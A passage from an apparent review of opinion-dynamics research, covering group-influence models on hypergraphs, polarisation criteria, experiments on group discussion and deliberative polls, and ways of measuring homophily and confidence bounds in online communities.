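Low exposure accompanies polarisation in these simulations, but it's hard to say how much of the polarisation it causes. Agents whose groups agree with them become more extreme, which increases agreement within their groups and lowers exposure. When Pérez-Martínez and colleagues calculated exposure at different levels of group influence, they used only runs that had ended polarised, so these figures offer no comparison between divided and united populations.

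In the pairwise model, exposure is the share of an agent's contacts who disagree with it, and attention is the total weight the agent gives to those opponents. In the example with two groups, exposure stays at one half as β rises, but attention to the opposing group falls from 50% to 12.5% to 2%. In Pérez-Martínez and colleagues' polarised runs, average exposure was well below one half when β was below 1 and rose towards one half when β was above 1. Attention fell steadily as β rose, to almost nothing at about β = 1. Strongly homophilous agents thus remained at the extremes although nearly half of their contacts disagreed with them.

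Exposure can therefore be low in a divided population because agents have persuaded their neighbours to agree with them. It can also be high because agents ignore each other, which leaves opinions as scattered as they were at the start.

### Many groups, and larger ones

Pérez-Martínez and colleagues next placed agents in an average of 3, 7 or 15 groups of three while keeping the number of pairwise contacts at ten. Polarisation became much rarer as the number of groups rose. The increase in polarisation that came with weak group influence shrank, and the polarised runs at β of about 0.5 disappeared when groups supplied most of the influence. Average exposure rose, although they note in the preprint that zero was still the most common exposure among agents with 15 groups.

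Belonging to many groups also favoured agreement in the adaptive voter model with splitting groups, and the explanation has the same weakness in both cases. Three, seven and fifteen groups of three put an agent in touch with up to 6, 14 and 30 people. Ten pairwise contacts can't cover all the pairs in seven or fifteen groups, so the overlap also falls, from 100% with three groups to 71% with seven and 33% with fifteen, and lower overlap reduces polarisation by itself. We can't tell from the simulations whether fifteen groups drawn from the same six friends would favour agreement.

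For larger groups, the evidence is a calculation for 100 agents in which every possible group exists. The β needed to keep two camps stable rises with group size, and simulations of the same population match this result.

The agent that drifted from 20 to 16 shows why. The table gives its target if the two camps are large and equal, every possible group of one size exists, and Λ is 20. The agent returns to its camp only if its target is above 16.

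| Group size | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 10.3 | 17.3 |

In groups of three, half of the agent's groups contain one ally and one opponent. Their opinions cancel out, so the group does not push the agent either way, but the agent still gives it weight that would otherwise go to groups of allies. In groups of four, many of the opposing groups contain one ally and two opponents. The ally brings the group closer in opinion to the agent, so the agent gives it about 1.4 times as much weight (with β at 1) as a group of three opponents.

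A mixed group like this has an average opinion of −6.7 rather than −20, but its push is just as strong because tanh has already levelled off. If influence were proportional to the group's average opinion, the push would be a third as strong, and the extra attention would not make up for it. How well mixed groups break up camps therefore depends on the shape of the influence function as well as on the groups' composition.

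The calculation also assumes a complete hypergraph, as Hickok and colleagues' theorem does, while the simulations of sparse networks used only pairs and groups of three. It is therefore unclear whether two camps would be preserved or dissolved if each agent belonged to a few large groups. A larger group is more likely to contain an opponent, but each agent would still have few groups.

### One side wins

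When many or large groups suppress polarisation in this model, they usually produce radical consensus instead. With Λ at 20, a population that agrees can't remain neutral, so everyone's opinion ends near 20 or everyone's ends near −20.

This can happen by chance to a population with no overall leaning. Suppose 1,899 agents start at random on either side, all hear one another and β is 0. One side will typically have about 44 more agents than the other. Every agent then has the same target, 20 × 44/1,899, or about 0.5, on the larger side. If the larger side is positive, all the agents come to hold slightly positive opinions, then reinforce one another until they reach 20.

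When two equal camps at 20 and −20 become a single camp at 20, the normalised standard deviation falls from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of 0, but the average distance from neutral stays at 20. A platform that judged its discussion groups only by how divided its users were would count this as a complete success.

Pérez-Martínez and colleagues describe their results for dense groups as consistent with earlier findings, including those from bounded-confidence models, that group interactions favour consensus. Opinions converge in both kinds of model, but to different values. If Hickok and colleagues' agents started from the same random opinions and reached consensus, it would be near 0, because their average opinion never changes.

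In the 2025 model, a united population becomes more moderate only if total influence falls, whether the reduction comes from pairs or groups. The number of groups doesn't affect total influence, because attention always adds up to 1. In Baumann and colleagues' model, by contrast, agents add up the pushes of all their contacts, so more contacts mean more influence. Raising the parameter for how controversial an issue is makes tanh steeper, so that even mild opinions exert a strong push. Doubling the number of people each active agent contacts halves the controversy needed to drive a population away from neutrality.

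If members of fifteen groups are more strongly influenced overall than members of three, adding groups to a moderate community might unite it at an extreme. The 2025 simulations can't show this because they hold total influence fixed at 20.

### Other functions, other starts, other measures

These results require some limit on influence. Without one, the push would be x rather than tanh(x), and with Λ at 20 a shared opinion would grow for ever. How a group's opinions combine also matters. Fontan and Zhang (2025), in *Collective decision-making dynamics in hypernetworks*, multiply the pushes of a group's other two members instead of averaging their opinions. Two supporters then push an agent towards support, but so do two opponents, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The rule therefore poorly describes a debate between two equal sides.

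If pairs and groups have equal weight and the pushes follow tanh, Fontan and Zhang's conditions make both neutrality and a decision in favour stable when the strength of influence is between about 1.44 and 2. In that range, a community stays undecided if it starts close to neutral and decides in favour if it starts with enough support. The 2025 model instead has a single threshold, with neutrality stable below a strength of 1 and unstable above it.

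Sparse pairs have a similar effect to sparse groups, so it is also unclear how much of the effect depends on groups. A useful control would replace each group of three with separate influence on each member from the other two, at the same total strength. If weak influence of this kind widened the range of polarised outcomes just as much, the cause would be the uneven extra weight on certain contacts. The two versions would differ most where a group is split. For example, two members with opinions of 20 and −15 almost cancel out when they influence the third separately, but exert nearly the full push as a group because their average is 2.5.

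The random start gives both sides about equal numbers and scatters them through the network. Baumann and colleagues report that their results hold when starting opinions are lopsided, but their agents seek out similar contacts, which can protect a minority. In a fixed network with 70% of agents on one side, two other group members chosen at random would both belong to the majority 49% of the time and both to the minority only 9% of the time, so far fewer minority agents would start with groups that supported them. A community whose groups were already sorted by opinion would presumably be harder to unite than the simulated one.

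The polarisation criterion is easy to meet. A run counts as polarised if the standard deviation of opinions is larger than the distance of their average from 0. For two camps at 20 and −20, this holds whenever the smaller camp has more than about 15% of the population. An 80 to 20 split therefore counts as polarised, while a 90 to 10 split counts as radical consensus, even though a tenth of the population is at the opposite extreme. The criterion also does not measure how extreme opinions are, so a population spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 would count as polarised. This hardly matters here, since an influence of 20 prevents a crowd from staying neutral, but the same test would be misleading in a community with weak influence.

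Some of the polarisation below β = 1 may also be temporary. The group simulations lasted 1,000 units of time. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues followed polarised populations that interacted in pairs at β = 0.5 for up to 100,000 units, and found that many soon united while a sizeable share stayed divided for a very long time. Larger populations were more likely to stay divided.

They also compared the pairwise model with answers to ten questions in the 2016 American National Election Study. The best-fitting β was higher for partisan issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border and the 2010 health care law, than for free trade or sending troops to fight Islamic State. That ordering is plausible, and the model reproduces the broad spread of answers better than bounded-confidence models, in which agents gather at a few exact opinions. But the comparison used only simulations that ended polarised,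 and the survey contains no information about groups. A single survey also can't show whether people reached their answers by influencing one another.

### When more contact divides

Other models predict that density has the opposite effect. *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies* (Thurner, Hofer and Korbel, 2025) combines homophily with social balance, people's tendency to side with their friends' friends and against their friends' enemies. In this model, strong polarisation appears abruptly once the number of social connections per person passes a critical level. *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation* had earlier found a similar threshold, above which society breaks into many small communities that cooperate internally and are hostile to the rest. Below it, there are enough friendly ties between groups to hold society together.

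In these models a tie can turn hostile, and every additional tie creates more triangles of people whose likes and dislikes must be consistent with each other. In the 2025 group model, an agent can pay less attention to an opponent, but any influence the opponent has pulls the agent towards the opponent's side, so more opponents mean more pressure to agree. Whether additional groups unite or divide a community may therefore depend on whether disagreement within them persuades people or makes them enemies.

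The type of tie may matter as well. Thurner and colleagues explain rising polarisation by an increase in close friendships. In *More connections, higher polarization*, Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for that increase. They argue that weak ties have become more common instead, and that among weak ties status matters more than balance. In Spanish school networks, a higher share of weak ties went with more status hierarchy, and more hierarchy with more polarisation. They measure polarisation by counting triangles with two or three hostile ties, without considering opinions, so a community in radical consensus could still score as highly polarised if its members disliked one another.

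## What experiments on human discussion show

Pérez-Martínez and colleagues base their reinforcing rule on decades of experiments in which discussion made groups more extreme. But a model needs a rule for how each person reacts to others, and several rules can produce the same shift in a group's average. To distinguish between these rules, researchers have varied who talks to whom and what they exchange.

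### Groups that already agree

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published the classic experiment on group polarisation in 1969. Their participants were 140 male secondary-school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students individually rated President de Gaulle and Americans, discussed the ratings in small groups until they agreed, then gave individual ratings again. As Brauer et al. (1995) summarise it, discussion strengthened the students' initially positive attitudes towards de Gaulle and initially negative attitudes towards Americans. If the students had only averaged their opinions, each group would have become more uniform without its average changing.

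By 1976 there were enough similar findings for David Myers and Helmut Lamm to review, and psychologists were arguing over two explanations. According to the *persuasive arguments* explanation, members of a group that leans in favour of something mostly know arguments in favour, but not all the same ones, so discussion gives each of them new reasons for what they already think. According to the *social comparison* explanation, people like to hold the view their group values at least as firmly as others do, so they move further towards it when they find out where the others stand. Only the first explanation requires people to hear new arguments.

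*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone can explain polarisation. It responds to Sanders and Baron (1977), who held that social comparison motivates the shifts and arguments only facilitate them. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review concluded that both contribute, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. Brauer et al. added that people can become more extreme by repeatedly stating their own view, a cause that none of the models above includes.

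Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested what happens when two populations hold separate discussions. They assigned 63 Colorado citizens to groups of about six, with separate groups for people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, spending about fifteen minutes on each issue trying to reach a joint decision. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after discussion. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative, so the gap between the opinions of the two cities' participants widened.

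The experiment included only about ten independent discussions, because its 63 participants were in groups of six and members of a group influence one another. Still, the argument and reinforcement models predict this result for a population that has sorted itself into like-minded groups.

### Groups that disagree

The two explanations of group polarisation make opposite predictions for evenly divided groups. Social comparison predicts that each side will move further in its own direction, while the persuasive arguments explanation predicts that the gap will narrow because each side hears reasons it didn't know. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports an experiment with 455 undergraduates in such groups. The gap between the sides shrank a lot, while the average of the whole group moved only slightly towards an extreme.

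This is hard to reconcile with bounded-confidence models of group discussion. Under the variance rule of Hickok and colleagues, a balanced debate between two distant camps changes no one's opinion. A modeller could raise the confidence bound enough for such groups to compromise, but the model would then rarely predict lasting division.

The best-known evidence on mixed groups comes from *deliberative polls*, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered essentially the same questions.

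The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Briefing materials gave the best arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Moderators were trained to hide their own views and tried to cover both sides. Panels of opposing experts answered the groups' questions. Nobody voted or had to reach a joint decision, and participants gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

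Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had started at the opposite end of the scale from the other party, and most other members with an opinion were on the same side as those at their party's extreme. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26, significantly on 19. The control group changed very little.

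The averages for individual proposals give a more complicated picture. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Grant more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.3 → 8.2 | 4.5 → 6.4 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
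| Require all cars, trucks and buses to have zero carbon emissions | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

On the three immigration proposals, both parties moved in the same direction. Democrats moved away from where Republicans had started, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. Averaging can't explain this, since a Democrat who compromised with Republicans would have moved toward admitting fewer refugees. Argument exchange can explain it, because a good argument for admitting refugees should push everyone the same way and have the most effect on people who had not heard it before.

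Group polarisation doesn't explain the shifts on all the proposals either. On protecting people who arrived as children, the midpoint between the two parties' averages rose from 6.7 to 7.7, further in the direction it already leaned. But on admitting fewer refugees, it fell from 5.2 to 3.6, from slight support to clear opposition. Something other than the initial balance of opinion must have determined the direction of the shifts, perhaps the quality of the arguments. Those arguments may have come from the briefing materials and experts rather than from other participants.

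People who started at the ends of the scale also moved towards the middle. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 averaged 6.5 afterwards. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because someone at 10 can only stay or move down, so a comparison with similar people in the control group is essential.

### Composition or procedure

America in One Room differed from the Colorado experiment in much more than the mix of opinions, so the two results don't establish that like-minded groups divide people and mixed groups bring them together. The groups in America in One Room were about twice as large and met for days rather than minutes. They had balanced briefing materials, trained moderators and access to experts, and they didn't have to reach a decision. The control group received none of this, so comparing participants with it measures the combined effect of mixed groups and all these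 other conditions.

Other experiments suggest that a group's composition and its procedure can each affect the outcome. The undergraduates in evenly split groups moved closer together without a weekend of expert panels. Fishkin and colleagues also cite a 2015 study in which the Finnish researchers Grönlund, Herne and Setälä gave like-minded groups information, moderators and rules for discussion. The groups opposed to immigration moved towards more permissive views. Good procedure may therefore supply the opposing arguments that a like-minded group lacks.

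In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of the other parts of a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed airport expansion first, and the other half began with revenue-sharing between towns. The researchers surveyed participants between the two sessions to compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had prepared for it in the same way but not yet discussed it. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, already a prominent local issue, and a much larger one on opinions about revenue-sharing. Fishkin and colleagues add that information alone produced little or no change in the deliberative polls that tested it separately.

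None of these designs separates the effect of group composition from that of moderators and balanced materials. An experiment that did so would need like-minded and mixed groups, each with and without moderators and balanced materials, and enough groups in each of the four conditions to compare groups rather than individuals. It would also have to hold group size constant, because larger random groups are more likely to include someone with an opposing view.

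The effects may not last either. PolicyEd (2022) describes the moderation in America in One Room as short-run and asks why people "ultimately went back to their old views". But in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found differences in voting between participants and the control group about a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement. A return to old views is hard to reconcile with models in which a compromise becomes a person's new opinion. People may keep a stable underlying view, or they may have gone home to the like-minded contacts who had shaped their views before.

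### Division by argument alone

The argument-exchange model of Mäs and Flache builds on persuasive arguments. An agent's opinion is the average of the arguments it currently considers relevant, where each argument in favour counts as 1 and each argument against as −1. An agent with four arguments in favour and two against therefore holds an opinion of 0.33. Each interaction works as follows:

1. Pick an agent at random, then pick a partner for it, with a preference for similar opinions.
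2. The partner passes on one of its relevant arguments, chosen at random.
3. If the argument is new to the agent, it replaces the agent's least recent one. If not, it only becomes the most recent.

If an agent at 0.33 meets another at 0.33, it may learn a new argument in favour that replaces an old one against. It then has five arguments in favour and one against, so its opinion rises to 0.67, which is higher than either agent's opinion before the conversation. This kind of change is more likely than the reverse because two thirds of a like-minded partner's arguments are in favour.

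A parameter h sets the strength of homophily. An agent chooses a partner with probability proportional to their similarity raised to the power h, where similarity is 1 for identical opinions and 0 for opposite extremes. For the agent at 0.33, an ally at 0.67 has a similarity of 0.83 and an opponent at −1 has a similarity of 0.33. The ally is 2.5 times as likely as the opponent to be chosen when h is 1, about 16 times as likely when h is 3, and about 1,500 times as likely when h is 8.

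Mäs and Flache ran 500 simulations of 20 agents at each whole value of h, the strength of homophily, from 0 to 8. All runs with h below 3 ended in consensus. At 3, one run ended in two camps at opposite extremes, and the share of runs that split this way rose with h. When homophily is weaker, agents occasionally talk to opponents and pass the opponents' arguments on to their own side, which prevents a split.

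With very strong homophily, a population can split even if everyone starts in complete agreement. In one run, 100 agents all started with an opinion of 0, each holding five arguments on each side. Chance differences in which arguments they heard first moved their opinions in different directions, and after about 300 updates per agent, almost all were at one extreme or the other. Averaging, bounded confidence and repulsion could not have started this split because they need an initial difference in opinion.

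To test the mechanism, Mäs and Flache asked 96 people, in sessions of eight, where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. In each session, four people received two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other four received the reverse. Each person then interacted by computer with the three others in their own group, followed by the four in the other group. Depending on the condition, they exchanged opinions, arguments or both. The table gives the average change per interaction in how far the opinions in a session had split into two opposing sets.

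| What people exchanged | With like-minded partners | With opposing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (not significant) | −1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| Both | +1.91 | −2.74 |

Arguments from like-minded partners drove the two halves apart, and this did not require any dislike between people. Arguments from opponents then brought them together faster than opinions alone did. In the arguments-only condition, division rose by about 5 points over the first three interactions and fell by about 11 over the next four, so people ended less divided than they began.

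The design favoured the model in one respect, because everybody in the same half started with the same single counter-argument, so only supporting arguments could be new to them when they met like-minded partners. Mäs and Flache did this because participants could always see every argument they had received, which ruled out forgetting. The experiment therefore shows that new supporting arguments make people more extreme, but not that like-minded people would mostly supply such arguments in an ordinary conversation. Mäs and Flache also had to exclude six of the 18 sessions because too many participants' starting opinions didn't match the arguments they received.

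The opinions-only condition tests the reinforcement equation's assumption that allies push an agent towards more extreme opinions simply by holding their own. Seeing an ally's opinion had no detectable effect of this kind, although four sessions may be too few to detect a small one. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments (2022)* reports that another experiment, which tried to measure reinforcement through social approval directly, was inconclusive. The evidence for reinforcement is therefore much stronger when people exchange reasons. If the reasons cause the push, it should weaken once allies have nothing new to tell one another, but in the equation it never weakens.

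### When people disagree strongly

Suppose a person whose opinion is at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 learns that someone else's is at 80. Averaging models predict a large move upwards, bounded-confidence models predict no move if the gap exceeds the bound, and repulsion models predict a move downwards. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments at the University of Groningen that tested these predictions.

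In the first experiment, 89 students gave their opinions on 31 issues, then repeatedly saw one other person's opinion on an issue and gave their own again. Across 617 such exchanges, people moved further when the other opinion was further from their own. The fitted equation implies that they moved towards the other person by an average of about 2 points when the gap was 20 points, and about 13 when it was 60. Influence neither stopped nor reversed at large distances.

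Some of that pattern may be noise. A person who happens to give an unusually high first rating will start further from most other people, and will probably give a lower second rating whatever they see. The experiment had no comparison group for measuring how much people would have moved anyway, because everybody in it saw somebody's opinion.

The second experiment, with 100 students, tried to make people dislike their partners. In some rounds, participants learned that their partner had betrayed them in a game or chosen to send them an insulting message. This made little difference to how they responded to the partner's opinion:

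| Response to the partner's opinion | Ordinary rounds | Disliking rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards it | 35% | 33% |
| Didn't change | 58% | 58% |
| Moved away from it | 7% | 9% |

After partners had also exchanged persuasive messages, 54% had moved towards the partner in both kinds of round. But the dislike was mild, as the average rating of partners fell only from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The typical "disliked" partner was therefore still slightly liked. The results are evidence against repulsion between strangers who disagree, but we can infer little from them about committed political enemies.

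Repulsion has better support outside the laboratory. *When Pull Turns to Shove (2020)* cites a field experiment in which Christopher Bail and colleagues exposed politically active Twitter users to 24 tweets a day from prominent members of the opposing party. After a month, users had moved away from that party's views, although in the original study the effect was clear only for Republicans. These users read messages from political elites and didn't talk to anyone, so the experiment is a poor guide to group discussion between opponents.

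Laboratory evidence doesn't support a sharp confidence bound either. *Human susceptibility to social influence and its neural correlates* also found that participants in an online study adjusted their ratings more after strong disagreement than after moderate disagreement. However, Starnini and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on wealth redistribution in which people converged more with peers they felt closer to. This supports the idea that people listen selectively, but feeling close to someone isn't the same as holding a similar opinion.

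People often ignore others' opinions, as the 58% who didn't change their minds illustrate, but the size of the disagreement may not be the reason. In experiments by Chacoma and Zanette, which Starnini and colleagues review, people most often kept their opinion, less often compromised and least often adopted the other person's. The difference in the two people's confidence predicted which they did, but how far apart their opinions were did not. If people with extreme opinions tend to be more confident, they will ignore most distant opinions, and a researcher who doesn't measure confidence could mistake this for a bound on disagreement.

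In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) fitted averaging, bounded confidence and repulsion models to 15 datasets, with and without two extra assumptions: that a person attends to one source at a time, and that a person sometimes isn't influenced at all. Including such assumptions improved predictions on 14 datasets, usually by far more than the choice between averaging and the other models did. On more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether the strength of influence depends on the size of the disagreement.

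A model's predictions depend heavily on why people keep their opinions. If everybody ignores others at random, averaging still leads to consensus, only more slowly. A confidence bound, where people ignore opinions too far from their own, can prevent consensus. A few confident people who never change their minds can also keep pulling others towards different opinions indefinitely.

### How much a majority counts

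Most of these tests used pairs, so they can't show how people respond to a majority. Starnini and colleagues describe a long dispute about this in social psychology. In social impact theory, each additional person adds less influence than the one before, which corresponds to a power q below 1 in the copying models. In theories of conformist transmission, majorities have more than proportional influence, which corresponds to q above 1.

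Experiments on social impact usually involve people without strong opinions, while experiments on conformity test people who already hold an opinion. Starnini and colleagues consider the second situation closer to the models, but even there the answer is uncertain, because a 2015 analysis of experimental data found conformist behaviour that was hard to distinguish from proportional copying.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that conformity works more like a threshold. His participants often went along with a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer, but a single dissenter drastically reduced the majority's influence. A rule under which people conform only to a unanimous group would produce this result. However, Asch asked about the lengths of lines, so the dissenter could confirm what participants saw. An ally in a political argument cannot provide that kind of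 confirmation, and people usually care more about the subject. According to EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni held that personal involvement makes group polarisation likely.

Group experiments also have to establish whom each person responded to. Thompson and colleagues warn that averaging over everyone present can make attraction look like repulsion. Suppose a person at 0.4 is in a group with others at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, listens only to the person at 0.6, and moves to 0.5. They have moved towards the person they listened to but away from the others' average of about 0.27. A researcher who recorded only the group's opinions would count this as repulsion.

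Battiston and colleagues list behavioural experiments among the new directions that group models make possible. Even experiments with groups of three could help to show which copying rule people follow. In experiments by Dvorak and colleagues (2024), described by Starnini and colleagues, people in groups of this size chose between options, saw what the other two had chosen, and chose again. When there are two options, a person who disagrees with one of the others should switch half as often as a person who disagrees with both if copying is proportional, and a quarter as often if it follows the squared rule.

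## Measuring the models' quantities in online communities

To forecast whether an online community will divide, a researcher needs its members' opinions at several points in time, a record of who shares groups with whom, and evidence of how people respond to disagreement. Laboratory participants can report their opinions before and after a conversation, but researchers studying online communities mostly have to infer them from what people write, share or follow. They can see who replied to whom, but not who read the discussion without posting.

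### How alike people's contacts are

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) compared users' opinions with those of their contacts in three datasets. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | A user's contacts | Opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| US politics forum on Reddit, 24 months from May 2018 | People the user replied to | Average leaning of a month's posts, from anti-Trump to pro-Trump, as judged by a text classifier |
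| Italian tweets about Covid vaccination, March 2021 | People the user replied to | Average stance of the user's tweets, as judged by a language model |
| Twitter users discussing contentious US political topics | People the user follows | Average political leaning of the websites the user linked to |

For each user with at least two contacts, Luan and colleagues measured the range of the contacts' opinions, from lowest to highest. For example, contacts at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 have a range of 0.3. They then replaced each user's contacts with the same number of people drawn at random from the whole population. In all three datasets, the real ranges were narrower than the random ones.

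The difference was moderate in the two reply networks. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.63 on Reddit and 0.59 for the Covid tweets. If the ranges followed bell curves, a real range would be narrower than a random one about two-thirds of the time.

Users were also closer, on average distance, to their real contacts than to random ones, but the effect was smaller (d was about 0.23 on Reddit and 0.22 for the Covid tweets). The people a user replied to therefore resembled one another more clearly than they resembled the user. In the Covid data, more than half of users held opinions outside the range of their contacts' opinions.

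A user's contact range tends to widen with their number of contacts, just as a discussion group's range widens with its size, so it does not measure tolerance. Someone who replies indiscriminately but rarely would look narrow-minded. Luan and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare whole populations, because their random networks preserve each user's number of contacts, but an individual's range is still hard to interpret.

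They also ran a stricter comparison, drawing random contacts from an interval about as wide as the user's real range. In each month of the Reddit data, 55% to 58% of users were closer on average to their real contacts than to these random ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. Homophily showed no sign of growing over the two years, although this comparison could miss a general narrowing of users' ranges. In the follower networks, the figure was generally above 60%.

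Luan and colleagues attribute the stronger pattern among followers to stronger ties and more polarised issues. That is plausible, but the researchers also inferred opinions differently in the follower data than in the reply data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of following someone.

The contacts of users with extreme opinions were often lopsided. For example, if a user at 0.9 replies to people between 0.4 and 0.95, the contacts extend 0.5 below the user and only 0.05 above. On Reddit and in the Covid tweets, extreme users' contacts tended to extend further towards opinions that were common in their community. The random networks showed much the same pattern, because nobody can be more than 0.1 above a user at 0.9 and moderates are usually more numerous. The pattern therefore need not mean that extreme users are more tolerant of moderates than of people who are even more extreme.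 In the follower networks, contacts extended about equally far on both sides.

### Contact without influence

Bounded-confidence models have one rule for who interacts and another for how opinions then change. Luan and colleagues tested only the first rule and make no claim about how opinions change.

Suppose a user at 0.5 replies only to people between 0.4 and 0.6. The user may be ignoring everyone else. The platform may be showing the user nobody else, in which case a persuasive post from someone at 0.9 might have a large effect. Or the user may be arguing with these people without learning from them. The recorded replies would be the same in all three cases, but a confidence bound would explain them only in the first.

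Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of users' choices from those of a recommender, and that their opinion scores don't detect hostility. They argue that hostile replies make their estimates of homophily conservative, since people often attack those they disagree with. They may be right about homophily, but if much of the contact is hostile, a narrow range is weaker evidence about whom people listen to.

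### Homophily in groups

All these measures treat contact as pairs, which can hide large differences in how people are grouped. Take 32 people, half of whom hold the opinion yes and half no, who talk in eight groups of four. Two ways of arranging them produce exactly the same mixture of pairs:

| | Every group has a lone dissenter | No group has a lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Four with three yes and one no, four with one yes and three no | One all yes, one all no, six split two against two |
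| Pairs that disagree | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| People whose group leans against them | 8 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| People who face unanimous opposition | 8 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Each person belongs to only one group, so average cross-cutting exposure is the share of people whose group leans against them. That share is 25% in the first arrangement and 75% in the second, although in both, on average, half of a person's fellow members disagree with them. If people switch only when everyone else in their group disagrees with them, a quarter of the population could switch in the first arrangement and nobody could in the second. A researcher who had data only on the pairs could not tell the two communities apart.

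Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg (2021), in *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily*, address this by giving each group composition its own score. The score divides how often people are in groups of that composition by how often they would be if the other members were chosen at random. By chance, three eighths of yes-holders would be in groups with exactly three yes-holders. In the arrangement with lone dissenters, three quarters of them are, so the score is 2, compared with 0 in the other arrangement.

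Veldt and colleagues studied the gender of scientific collaborators and the party of legislators who sponsor bills together, and in both they found patterns that pairwise measures cannot fully capture. They also proved that some natural definitions of group homophily are impossible to satisfy. According to *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (2026), when groups have an odd number of members, two sides cannot each be over-represented in every kind of group where that side has the majority.

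Groups of three show why. In an evenly divided population, chance produces three groups split two to one for every unanimous group. If both sides behave alike, people are over-represented in two-to-one majorities only when there are more than three split groups per unanimous group, and in unanimous groups only when there are fewer than three. These conditions cannot both hold, so no such community would count as homophilous if a researcher required both.

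Online discussions also vary in size and often involve more than two positions. In *Measuring the higher-order homophily in a general social hypergraph*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues extend the scores to groups of different sizes. *Generalizing Homophily to Simplicial Complexes* (2022) allows three or more categories of people. To apply these measures to a forum, a researcher could treat each comment thread as a group and use the number of threads a user posts in as that user's hyperdegree. But this would leave out users who read without posting, and in a thread with thousands of comments it would group people who never saw each other's posts.

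### Estimating how people respond

Even a complete record of groups would not show how people respond to disagreement. Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022), in *Change my Mind*, tried to estimate this for users of the same Reddit politics forum by working out each user's confidence bound from one month to the next.

Suppose a user scores 0.40 and interacts with people at 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The method first averages the user's score with the nearest contact's, which gives 0.425. It then averages that result with the next contact's score to get about 0.51, and averages again with the last contact's to get about 0.71. If the user scores 0.52 the following month, the estimate of 0.51 is the closest, so the method counts only the first two people as having influenced the user. It sets the bound at 0.20, the distance between the user's original score and the second person's.

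Most users had an estimated bound below 0.2, which Pansanella and colleagues interpret as close-mindedness. However, the method also assigns a bound to users whom nobody influenced. If the same user stays at 0.40, or moves away from all three contacts to 0.35, the closest estimate is 0.425, so the method assigns a bound of 0.05. The low bounds may therefore partly reflect users who ignored everyone, however close or distant their opinions were.

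Some apparent changes of opinion are also probably measurement errors, because the text classifier averaged 83% accuracy in validation and scores are noisy for users who post little in a month. Luan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say the attempt gave only limited support to bounded-confidence updating.

Some of these quantities would be hard to estimate even with better records. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, simulated a version of the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, then tried to recover its settings from the results. They assumed that a researcher knows everyone's starting opinion, every meeting, and whether each meeting led to a compromise. When they knew how far people move in each compromise, they could estimate the bound accurately. When they knew the bound and estimated that distance, their estimates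 were consistently about 10% to 15% too high. When they estimated both together, quite different combinations sometimes fitted almost equally well.

Real data rarely include every meeting, which creates further ambiguity. If two people's opinions are 0.4 apart and a month later are 0.2 apart, the two may have met once and each moved a quarter of the way towards the other, or met twice and each moved about 15% of the way at each meeting.

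The opinion scale matters too. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) shows that changing the scale can turn one standard model into another. For example, people at 0.1 and 0.3 are as far apart as people at 0.7 and 0.9. Squaring all the scores keeps everyone in the same order but shrinks the first gap to 0.08 and widens the second to 0.32. If people compromise only within a bound of 0.2, the first pair can compromise on the squared scale but the second cannot.

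### Forecasts against no change

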